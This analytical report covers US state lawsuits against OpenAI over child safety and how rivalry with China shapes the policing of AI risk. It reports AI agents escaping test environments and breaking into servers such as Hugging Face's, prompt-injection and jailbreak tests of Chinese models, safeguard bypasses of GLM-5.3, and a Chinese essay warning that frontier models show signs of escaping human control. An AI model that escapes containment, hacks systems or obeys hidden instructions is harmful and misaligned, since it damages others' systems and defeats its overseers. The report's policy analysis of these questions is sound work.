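Under consumer-protection law, a state can have an easier case to win than a family suing over a child's death. A parent who sues for wrongful death has to show that the chatbot caused the death, which is very hard to prove when the death was a suicide. A state can usually win by showing that the company misled the public about how safe its product was. The penalties can also be large. In a complaint against OpenAI, the Florida Attorney General puts the number of Florida users under 13 in the tens of thousands. If a court counted one violation for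 each child, 10,000 such children would expose the company to $100 million in penalties at the maximum of $10,000 per willful violation.

Attorneys general had already tried this method on social media. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that a New Mexico jury ordered Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to pay $375 million for calling its platforms safe for children. The state argued that Meta knew they were not. In August 2026 a judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million. Separate litigation that 42 attorneys general brought in 2023 led to a settlement that could cost Meta up to $18 billion.

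Paul Nolette, a political scientist at Marquette University, argued in *Federalism on Trial* (2015) that attorneys general use lawsuits like these to make national policy. A company that settles with enough states has to change how it does business everywhere, so the terms work much like a regulation that no legislature passed. Many Republicans once objected to this, and they founded the Republican Attorneys General Association in 1999, soon after the states' settlement with tobacco companies, partly to resist such suits. In *Change and Continuity in the Role of State Attorneys General in the Obama and Trump Administrations* (2018), Nolette and Colin Provost found that attorneys general were dividing by party over federal policy but still worked together on consumer cases.

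Florida fits Nolette's argument well. Its legislature had failed to pass AI bills, and *Florida is now OpenAI's biggest problem in red America* pointed out that Uthmeier's lawsuit pursued some of the bills' aims, such as parental consent.

Attorneys general also have personal reasons to bring these cases. Many later run for governor or senator, and a lawsuit on behalf of children offends almost no voters. Outside lawyers can also lower the cost, because states often pay private firms a share of the money recovered. Florida's complaint lists three lawyers from one such firm, Keller Postman, but does not give the firm's terms.

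Republicans probably also chose child protection because it let them attack OpenAI without openly defying Trump. He wanted states to leave AI companies alone, but his December 2025 order proposed to spare state child-safety laws.

### From Character.AI to OpenAI

After Garcia sued, several states began investigating Character.AI, and other families filed their own suits. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. At that early stage, she declined to hold that a chatbot's output is speech under the First Amendment.

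The issue grew quickly that August. Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children, and 44 attorneys general told AI companies to stop such interactions. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped him plan his suicide. Raine's father and Garcia testified before a Senate subcommittee the next month.

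On September 11, 2025, the FTC opened a study of companion chatbots. It used its Section 6(b) power to order reports from Alphabet, Character.AI's parent company, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI on how they tested for harm to minors, enforced age limits and made money from users' engagement. Only Republican commissioners were left to vote on the study, but their choice of companies was largely even-handed. It included most of those whose chatbots children were likely to use, among them Elon Musk's xAI, and left out Anthropic, which does not allow minors to use Claude. The chairman, Andrew Ferguson, did bring in a second agenda when he announced the study, saying that the United States also had to remain a global leader in AI.

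In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to more than a dozen technology companies about chatbots that flatter users or encourage their delusions. In early January, Character.AI and Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. On January 8, Kentucky's Republican attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character.AI. Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) called his case the first by a state over harm from a chatbot.

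In June, a coalition of state attorneys general also demanded internal documents from OpenAI about its handling of minors and of consumers' data, according to Miller (2026) in *US state AGs' probe into ChatGPT adds to growing legal pressure*. ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable users* named New York and California, both with Democratic attorneys general, as the coalition's leaders. By October, the coalition included 42 states. OpenAI said it was cooperating and would "engage constructively" with the attorneys general's offices.

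Character.AI voluntarily barred minors from open-ended chats in late 2025. When it went bankrupt in October 2026, state attorneys general warned that a buyer could lift the ban. In November, 42 of them opposed the company's plan to sell its users' private chats. The chats came from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns*, 2026). In early December, the company announced that a buyer had bid more than $32 million and would not receive the accounts or data of users under 18 (Character.AI, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The sale still needed court approval, but the states seem to have kept minors' data out of it without suing.

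### How common and how serious are the harms?

Pew Research Center (2025) found in *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* that 64 percent of Americans aged 13 to 17 used chatbots and about three in ten used them every day. In *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, reported that 72 percent of teenagers had tried an AI companion. About a third of those users had felt uncomfortable with something the companion said or did.

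Severe harm is much rarer and harder to measure. OpenAI (2025) estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that 0.15 percent of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is around 1.2 million people of all ages. But the estimate counts people in distress, most of whom may have been so before they opened ChatGPT. In a 2023 federal survey, about one in five American high school students said they had seriously considered suicide in the past year, so any product that most teenagers use will reach many who are already at risk.

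The chat logs in the lawsuits are serious evidence about particular cases, but not about how often such cases happen. The cause is in dispute even in those cases. OpenAI told the court in Raine's case that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had worked around its safeguards. For *Fake Friend* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, collected 1,200 ChatGPT answers to prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, and judged 53 percent of them harmful. The safeguards were evidently weak in mid-2025, but the researchers chose prompts likely to produce bad answers, so ordinary teenagers would have seen a much lower rate.

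Chatbots may also help some young people. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents and Young Adults* (McBain et al., 2025) reports that about 13 percent of surveyed Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and 93 percent of those found it helpful. This is weak evidence of a benefit, because people can find advice helpful without getting better, but it suggests that a complete ban would take away something some young people find useful.

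The evidence also goes out of date quickly. Many incidents in Florida's complaint involved GPT-4o, which OpenAI retired in February 2026, according to Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*. A company can still owe penalties for incidents involving a retired model, but those incidents make it harder to justify an emergency order, which is meant to stop ongoing harm.

### Florida's lawsuit

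Florida's case began with a mass shooting at Florida State University, in which a gunman killed two people. A year later, on April 9, 2026, Attorney General James Uthmeier announced an investigation of OpenAI, saying that its activities had "hurt kids, endangered Americans, and facilitated the recent FSU mass shooting" (Fabbro, *Florida AG Says Launched An Investigation Into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026). After prosecutors reviewed the gunman's conversations with ChatGPT, Uthmeier opened a criminal investigation. He said that if ChatGPT were a person, "it would be facing charges for murder" (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026).

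The civil suit followed on June 1. It brings ten counts against OpenAI, most of them also against its chief executive, Sam Altman. Four of the ten rely on the state's consumer-protection statute, and one of those concerns data from children under 13. The other six are negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

The June complaint already included catastrophic risk in its defective design claim, which depends on weighing a product's dangers against its benefits. Uthmeier's office listed "the extinction of humanity" among the dangers, citing OpenAI's acknowledgment of the possibility, then turned to the "more immediate" dangers of self-harm, violence and addiction. When Uthmeier announced the suit, though, he asked for less, saying that OpenAI should pay and change ChatGPT "to ensure that there are parental controls", according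 to the Ocala Gazette's *Florida sues OpenAI, citing FSU shooting*. Radio Royal's *Florida becomes first state to sue OpenAI* reported OpenAI's reply that it already gave parents monitoring tools, predicted users' ages, and put anyone whose age was uncertain into a more protective version.

OpenAI moved Florida's lawsuit to federal court in July, a step the state had apparently prepared for. In Florida's earlier suit against Meta, a judge had ruled that the state's claims under the federal children's privacy law could not go forward in its home court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida AG Unable to Shift Meta Child Privacy Case to Home Turf*. Against OpenAI, Florida cited that law only as a standard for what counts as unfair under state law. The approach worked, and the federal judge sent the case back to state court. She also found that "complete preemption" did not apply, according to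 *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026). That doctrine only determines which court hears a case, so OpenAI can still argue in state court that federal law overrides Florida's claims.

### The September motion

On September 28 Uthmeier asked the Highlands County court for a temporary injunction, an order that would bind OpenAI before any trial. Some of his requests fit the harm to children much more closely than others.

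| What Florida asked the court to order | Harm it would address | Fit with harm to children |
|---|---|---|
| No data from children under 13 without parental consent and other safeguards | Loss of privacy | Close |
| No misleading claims about safety, reliability or accuracy | Parents' misplaced trust | Close |
| No human-like manner, including first-person language, and no prolonging of conversations | Emotional dependence | Fairly close, but adults would lose these features too |
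| No ChatGPT for minors in Florida | Any harm from ChatGPT to minors | Direct but very broad |
| No new models without independent guardrails | Break-ins by AI agents | Weak |

For the last request, Uthmeier relied on incidents that did not involve children. Stan lists a breach of the AI model host Hugging Face, an attack on the coding service RubyGems, attempted hacks of US government websites, and an agent's access to an Australian Medicare statistics portal. According to *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (Sutton, 2026), OpenAI sometimes did not know what its systems were doing.

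These incidents do help Florida's deception claim. If OpenAI told parents that it had its systems under control while its agents were breaking into other people's servers, a court could find the statement false. But an order barring the false statement would fix that without stopping new models.

Uthmeier's lawyers also told the court that "the Defendants themselves have publicly endorsed" such an order, and Uthmeier said Altman could join the request if he had meant what he said about slowing down. This argument is good in a debate but weaker in court, because a company can sincerely want every developer to slow down and still refuse to stop alone while its rivals carry on. An order against OpenAI alone might reduce the risk from its models but let a developer not under a court order take the lead.

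### The eight lawsuits

The eight attorneys general filed separately on October 14 so that they could try their cases before local juries, according to Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*. He uses Arizona's suit as a guide to the states that relied only on consumer-protection law. It has five counts:

1. deception about safety, suitability for teenagers, human oversight and app-store ratings;
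2. deception by hiding design features, such as flattery and a human-like manner, that make users dependent;
3. unfairly selling a dangerous and addictive product without adequate testing or age verification;
4. unfairly offering unlicensed and often inaccurate medical, legal and accounting advice;
5. deception about test environments that failed to contain AI agents, which led to hacking that OpenAI hid from consumers.

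Other states added their own claims. Arkansas alleged negligence, public nuisance, defective design and violations of its privacy law for children and teenagers. Montana used its general privacy law, which restricts design features that keep minors online longer. Iowa cited harm to older residents, which can bring higher penalties.

Much of the publicity for these suits was about child protection, but the legal claims are about misleading consumers of any age. Only the first and third of Arizona's counts clearly concern minors. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused OpenAI of using children as "lab rats" (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). A jury in Arizona could reject that accusation and still find that OpenAI had misled adults about its agents.

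The remedies sought also went further than the publicity suggested. Arkansas asked for $10,000 per violation and a pause on testing advanced models, according to *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (Stan, 2026). The states also asked courts to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. OpenAI answered that "many other AI products lack" its protections for young users, including the ChatGPT for Teens features it introduced in August, and repeated its call for industry-wide policies.

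Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) called the effort bipartisan, but the only Democrat involved was Kris Mayes of Arizona. Still, OpenAI was not an obvious enemy of the Republican Party, since it supplied the Pentagon and its president was among the largest donors to the industry's political network. Most Democratic attorneys general were also already investigating the company through the 42-state coalition. Party affiliation may therefore have affected how quickly officials sued more than whether they worried about children.

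The suit's timing is weak evidence of a political motive. Six of the eight states, including Arizona, were due to elect an attorney general on November 3, less than three weeks after the suit was filed. But most states hold that election in midterm years, so almost any suit filed that October would have looked suspicious. The recent hacking incidents had also given officials a new reason to act.

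### Can a consumer-protection court judge model development?

A court can easily handle Arizona's fifth count. It would compare what OpenAI told the public about oversight and testing with what its staff knew, as courts do in ordinary fraud cases. It could then impose penalties and order the company to correct its statements, without deciding how anyone should train a model.

Controlling development is much harder. Florida's rules of procedure require an injunction to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail, so that the company knows what would put it in contempt. "Aligned with human values" falls far short of that, because researchers have no agreed test for it and people disagree about the values. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an order that told a company to run a "reasonable" data-security program, because the order set no clear standard. State courts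 don't have to follow that decision, but OpenAI will surely cite it.

Uthmeier's request for independent guardrails is more workable. The FTC has often settled data-security cases by requiring outside assessments every two years, and a court could similarly appoint an expert or approve an auditor. The court would still have to decide which dangers to test for and how much risk to accept, and a consumer statute written for misleading advertisements gives very little guidance on either. The pause on testing that Arkansas wants could do harm if a judge worded it broadly, because developers also use testing to find dangerous behavior.

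A county judge in Florida could also end up deciding how fast OpenAI's research proceeds for everyone, because the company develops its models mainly in California and sells them worldwide. The state can answer that OpenAI chose to sell the results in Florida. That is a good reason to let Florida decide what OpenAI may sell there, but a weaker reason to let it control research elsewhere.

### Speech, privacy and age checks

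OpenAI also argues more broadly that the First Amendment protects what ChatGPT writes. It has raised this defense in a suit over the Florida State University shooting, where a victim's widow is contesting it, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The defense is weaker against a claim that OpenAI's own advertising was false, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech.

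The First Amendment argument is much stronger against Florida's request to keep minors off ChatGPT. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court held that states have no "free-floating power to restrict the ideas to which children may be exposed". A complete ban would block homework help and questions about current events as well as dangerous conversations. The Court did uphold age checks in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), but that case was about websites with sexual material that states may lawfully keep from minors, and most of what ChatGPT writes is not such material.

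Florida's social media law, which bans younger children from some accounts and limits teenagers' access, has had mixed results in court. In August 2025 a federal judge found the law likely unconstitutional and refused to make Snapchat comply (Bloomberg Law, *Florida Bid to Ban Kids From Snapchat Blocked by Federal Court*, 2025). That November, in a related case, a divided appeals court let the state enforce the law while an appeal continued. That decision makes Florida's request less hopeless than it would have looked a year earlier, but limits on accounts with addictive features are still easier to defend than a ban on a general source of information.

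Age checks also affect adults, because a company cannot identify minors without checking all its users in some way. Asking for identity documents or face scans creates a store of sensitive data and ends anonymous use, which matters to people asking about their health or an abusive partner. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which a contractor had handled for age-related appeals. OpenAI's age prediction requires less from most users, but it has to analyze their behavior and will sometimes treat adults as children. A strict ban on minors would push OpenAI to collect more data about all its users, even though Florida wants it to collect less about children.

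## How does rivalry with China affect which AI risks are policed?

On October 19, 2026, five days after eight states sued OpenAI, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) made public an order against the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The department told most civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's models and any technology developed with them, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026).

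Rivalry with China gives officials a reason to act against Chinese AI and to leave American developers alone so that those companies keep their lead. As a result, officials could treat the same danger differently depending on where a model comes from.

### The DeepSeek bans

DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, when it released R1, a cheap model that roughly matched one of OpenAI's best. On January 31, Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, banned it from state devices. The other apps he banned that day included the social networks RedNote and Lemon8 and the stock-trading apps Webull and Moomoo, according to Government Technology, so he was evidently acting against links to China rather than anything specific to AI. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. federal and state governments moving quickly to restrict use of DeepSeek* (2025) reports that New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, followed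 on February 10, citing surveillance and censorship, and that Virginia followed a day later. Abbott expanded his list in January 2026, according to Hoodline's *Abbott cracks down on China linked tech* (2026).

Congress put similar bans into the defense authorization act for 2026. Section 1532 bars the Pentagon from using AI from DeepSeek, from its parent company High Flyer, or from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Another section covers the intelligence agencies. The law firm Freshfields notes that the defense ban is aimed mainly at one corporate family, and compares it to the ban on equipment from the telecoms company Huawei in the act for 2019.

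The fullest public case against DeepSeek came from the House Select Committee on China in April 2025. The committee made four accusations:

- DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a company that the US government has designated as a Chinese military company;
- it covertly shapes its answers to fit Communist Party propaganda, as Chinese law requires;
- it very probably used unlawful distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of someone else's;
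- it appears to run on advanced Nvidia chips, reportedly including tens of thousands that the US restricts from export to China.

The last two harm American companies and export policy, but they do not make the product more dangerous to use. None of the four involves mass casualties or loss of control.

The accusation about DeepSeek's handling of data is a good reason to keep the app off government devices. American chatbots also store what people type, but China's 2017 intelligence law requires Chinese organizations to help with the state's intelligence work. An American agency can reasonably treat that as worse than an American court order. A company's nationality is relevant because it determines which government can demand the data. But a rule can address this risk without mentioning nationality. Italy's privacy regulator had already blocked DeepSeek under a law that covers companies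 from any country.

The same argument is much weaker for the model itself, because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. An agency can download them and run them on its own servers without sending anything to China. The DHS order covers those copies too. *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026) reported that the department saw "multiple threat vectors", such as servers in China and the possibility of China obtaining sensitive data. The BBC wrote that DHS had not specified the threats. Both accounts could be right if the department named general dangers without giving details. China objected to the "overstretching of the concept of national security".

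DHS issued the order in late July, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*, but didn't publish it until almost three months later. Agencies may have needed the time to remove the software, or officials may not have wanted to announce the ban just before Trump met Xi Jinping in September. Experts quoted in The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) said the order might also lead software firms and cloud providers to avoid Chinese models.

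### Government tests of Chinese models

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has produced much better evidence than the politicians have. In September 2025, it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. One test covered hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as leading American models to obey the attacker. When the testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's refusals, that model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

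Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented CAISI's results as a contest of "American vs. adversary AI" and said they showed that "American AI dominates". The choice of subject was political from the beginning, because the Trump administration had instructed CAISI in its AI Action Plan to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. CAISI later published several more such evaluations.

| Chinese model | CAISI's assessment | Main finding |
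|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | Most capable Chinese model at its release |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About eight months behind the American frontier |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with mixed safeguards |
| Kimi K3, tested jointly with the UK | July 2026 | Ahead of GLM-5.2 at hacking, but far behind the best American models |
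| GLM-5.3 | September 2026 | Most capable open-weight model yet at hacking |

Some of CAISI's later findings were inconvenient for the administration. In 2025 it had reported that DeepSeek cost more to use than a comparable American model, but in May 2026 it found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven tests (CAISI, 2026). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reported that no publicly known hijacking attack succeeded against the Chinese model. CAISI would probably not have published these results if it were only looking for bad news about China.

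The GLM-5.2 assessment also covered more serious dangers than propaganda. The model refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but it never refused any of ten tasks that asked it to build a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw in other software. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did. CAISI reported no tests of censorship this time.

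However, the comparison partly reflects the difference between open and closed models rather than between Chinese and American ones. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, while the American models in the safeguard tests had their developers' extra filters switched on. This setup is realistic, since anyone can download GLM-5.2 and run it without filters, but the same would be true of an American model with public weights. The 2025 evaluation included such a model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, but CAISI's summary gives the jailbreak result only for the American models as a group.

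The government also tests American models, but mostly in private. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. It had already run more than 40 evaluations, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. But in the list of CAISI's publications from NIST, its parent agency, nearly all the recent assessments of particular models are of Chinese ones. Even in the Kimi K3 test, the government did not name the top American models whose average score of 76.2 percent it compared with the Chinese model's 32.2 percent, according to Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

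CAISI has a fair reason to publish more about the weaknesses of Chinese models. American companies volunteer their unreleased models and might stop if CAISI published every weakness, but it needs no permission to test Chinese models whose weights are public. In one respect American companies face the stricter process, because the government sees their models before customers do. Still, a buyer or a state attorney general who relies on public reports will learn much more about the failures of Chinese models than of American ones.

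### GLM-5.3 and the limits of a ban

The most serious case involves Z.ai, also called Zhipu, which makes the GLM models. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, it warned that the model was very good at exploiting security flaws and said it would therefore hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

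The delay evidently didn't fix the problem. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues got past the model's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time, using simple techniques that all failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic sells closed models and gains if customers distrust free Chinese ones. But CAISI had separately confirmed GLM-5.3's hacking ability, and the model got the best result that the security firm Irregular had yet recorded for an openly available model. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

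DHS's order targeted DeepSeek, but Z.ai should have worried the government more if the concern was hacking. When DHS issued the order, GLM-5.3 did not exist yet, but CAISI had already rated Z.ai's GLM-5.2 above DeepSeek's best model on hacking. Z.ai was on the Entity List, which limits what Americans can sell to it but does not restrict copies of its models. DeepSeek was a more sensible target if the concern was data, because its app was widely known.

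Banning either company from government offices can protect those agencies, but it would not stop a criminal who has a copy of its models from using them. In September and October, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions with a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model, according to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). Fixing vulnerable software faster would help much more, and Fasano and colleagues point out that GLM-5.3 can also help defenders do that.

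### The November 2026 House report

On November 20, Republican committee chairmen Andrew Garbarino (Homeland Security) and John Moolenaar (China) published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. They had asked for documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

The chairmen's complaint changed during the investigation. In their April letter to Airbnb, they warned about censorship and exposing sensitive prompts, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models*. Airbnb then told them it runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. By November the committees accepted that this substantially reduces the risk of sending data to China, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence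 on Chinese AI* (2026). Censorship of answers about Chinese politics also matters much less in an assistant that answers questions about holiday rentals.

The chairmen now argued mainly about dependence on Chinese models. They compared the models to Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and Congress later funded a $5 billion program to replace. Airbnb and DoorDash both used Chinese models, though neither had paid a Chinese developer anything. Airbnb's handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families and thought one of them would take six months to replace.

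The comparison is only partly convincing. A telecoms company needs updates and repairs from its supplier, which gives the supplier continuing influence, whereas Airbnb can keep running its downloaded copy even if Alibaba disappears. But the chairmen are right that a model is harder to trace than a radio tower, because other companies can modify it, rename it and build it into their own products.

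They also warned that Chinese models' behavior can differ in ways that ordinary tests may miss. The security firm CrowdStrike provided some evidence for this in November 2025, when it reported that DeepSeek's R1 wrote insecure code more often if a request mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China, such as Tibet, though the firm thought this was probably an accident of training. But any model can have hidden flaws, and American developers also keep most of their training data secret.

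The double standard is clearest in the recommendations. The chairmen objected that anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight Chinese model for a few thousand dollars. They then called for a national effort to build American open-weight models, whose safeguards people could strip in the same way. American models would address their worries about dependence and propaganda, but not about hacking. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists other proposals, including a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and an "AI bill of materials". The bill of materials would list the models inside a product, which would be useful whatever country they came from.

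Chinese experts called the inquiry politically driven in the Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026). This was predictable, since the Global Times is a Communist Party newspaper. But the chairmen themselves described much of their concern as a matter of market share, so the link between safety enforcement and rivalry with China did not depend on a hidden motive in this case.

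### Securitization

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde called this kind of argument securitization. Somebody with authority presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something valued, such as a nation. If the audience accepts the claim, leaders can take measures that normal politics would not allow, such as acting in secret or skipping the usual procedures. The theory applies whether or not the threat is real.

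By this standard, the DeepSeek bans are only mildly exceptional, because governments have always chosen their own software. It is more unusual that DHS could act for almost three months without public notice and then give only general reasons. Banning private companies from using a free model on their own servers would go much further, and the chairmen did not ask for that outside government contracts and sensitive infrastructure.

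Securitization can also help people who worry about catastrophic risk, because officials who resist regulation may accept it as a national security measure. In May 2026 the White House was considering executive action on cybersecurity and a "pre-clearance" system for new models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Pre-clearance would be much stricter than the Utah disclosure bill that the White House had opposed three months earlier.

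### Would regulation hand China the lead?

Rivalry with China is also used to argue for regulating American AI companies less. *The US Must Win the AI Race*, from the House Select Committee on China, describes a "new Cold War" with AI at its center, and Trump cited the race as a reason to override state AI laws. The argument depends on four premises: that China is close behind, that regulation would slow American companies enough to matter, that China does not similarly restrain its own companies, and that losing the lead would be worse than the harm regulation prevents.

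Chinese AI models are fairly close behind American ones. Mahmood (2026), testifying for the America First Policy Institute, cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as an OpenAI model from the previous December and matched an Anthropic model from February on hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute put open-weight models four to seven months behind on hacking. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that by December 3 the best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. These estimates use different tests and leave out models that American companies have not released.

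Whether regulation would threaten America's lead of three to eight months over China depends heavily on the kind of regulation. A long halt to new models, such as the one Florida requested from OpenAI, could use up the whole lead if a court applied it to every American developer. Publishing a safety plan and reporting accidents, as California requires, takes some staff time but would hardly cause months of delay. People who cite the race as an argument against all regulation are relying on the delay that the strictest kind would cause.

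The chairmen's own findings also weaken the case for regulatory restraint. They concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models through fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries. If so, faster American progress also speeds up China's to some extent, and rules that made American companies protect their models better would extend the American lead.

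China regulates its AI companies, contrary to the premise that it leaves them alone. Since August 2023 it has required companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public to uphold "core socialist values", and those whose services could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. China added rules on labeling AI-generated content in 2025. In November 2026 its economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier despite these rules.

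But most of the Chinese rules in force are about political content and apply to services for people in China. They do much less to stop a company from publishing a model that helps foreigners hack banks. Chinese developers do face rules, but Americans who say their rules on catastrophic risk are weaker are probably right.

The last premise, which compares a Chinese lead with the ordinary harms of AI, is a value judgment, and it is stronger than critics sometimes allow. If the Chinese government controlled the most capable AI, it could gain a large military advantage and more power to watch and censor people. But the premise is weaker if the danger is that nobody can control a very advanced system, because building one first would then bring little benefit.

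People also use "AI safety" to mean different things in this debate. After the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Daniel Cochrane and Autumn Dorsey of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued in the Washington Examiner's *‘Green computing’ and woke AI is a gift to China* that ideological projects in the name of safety would help China win. Their examples, carbon targets and diversity policies, have little to do with weapons or loss of control, but a reader could easily end up opposing safety rules of every kind.

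### Does talk of a race change people's minds?

There is little direct evidence that rivalry with China reduces support for regulation. In the closest experiment, reported in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe gave some Americans a message about national advantage, the risk of war, or the interests of humanity as a whole. They then asked all respondents whether the US should invest more in military AI and whether it should cooperate with China to avoid an arms race. On average, people agreed weakly with both, so many apparently did not see them as alternatives. But neither question was about rules for companies at home, and the survey is from 2018, long before most people had used a chatbot.

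A newer survey of seven countries, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that support for regulating AI was highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States. Political ideology did not affect support, but people who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive. People in China and the United States evidently do not think that competition rules out regulation. The survey does not show how they would respond if a politician told them that a particular law would let the other country win, and people in China may be cautious about disagreeing with official policy.

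The argument that the US is in an AI race with China has influenced legislation more than lawsuits. The White House used it to help justify its campaign against state AI laws, but Florida still sued OpenAI and the FTC still investigated the leading American developers.

### The talks with China

Rivalry can also produce safety measures, because each side has reason to fear the other's accidents. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the US announced regular talks on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In October, Chan described the channel as an American proposal for a notification system, so it may not have been working yet. DHS published its ban on DeepSeek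 the same month, which suggests the two governments can negotiate over shared dangers while restricting each other's products.

The US and Chinese leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said that AI should stay "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Without an agreed text or inspections, neither country can easily show that the other has broken the agreement.

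Chinese officials have also begun to write in strong terms about losing control of AI. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main journal of theory, published an essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The party publishes *Qiushi* largely for its own officials, so the essay is better evidence of real concern than a speech to foreign diplomats would be, though China could still be using the subject to slow its rival down. It is also only an essay, and Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 less than three months earlier.

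An incident channel is useful only if each government learns about incidents quickly. No federal law on frontier AI yet requires American developers to report incidents. California's law does, and New York's will from January 2027, but the White House has argued for a year, partly because of the race with China, that states should not have such laws.

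## What do congressional hearings on AI examine?

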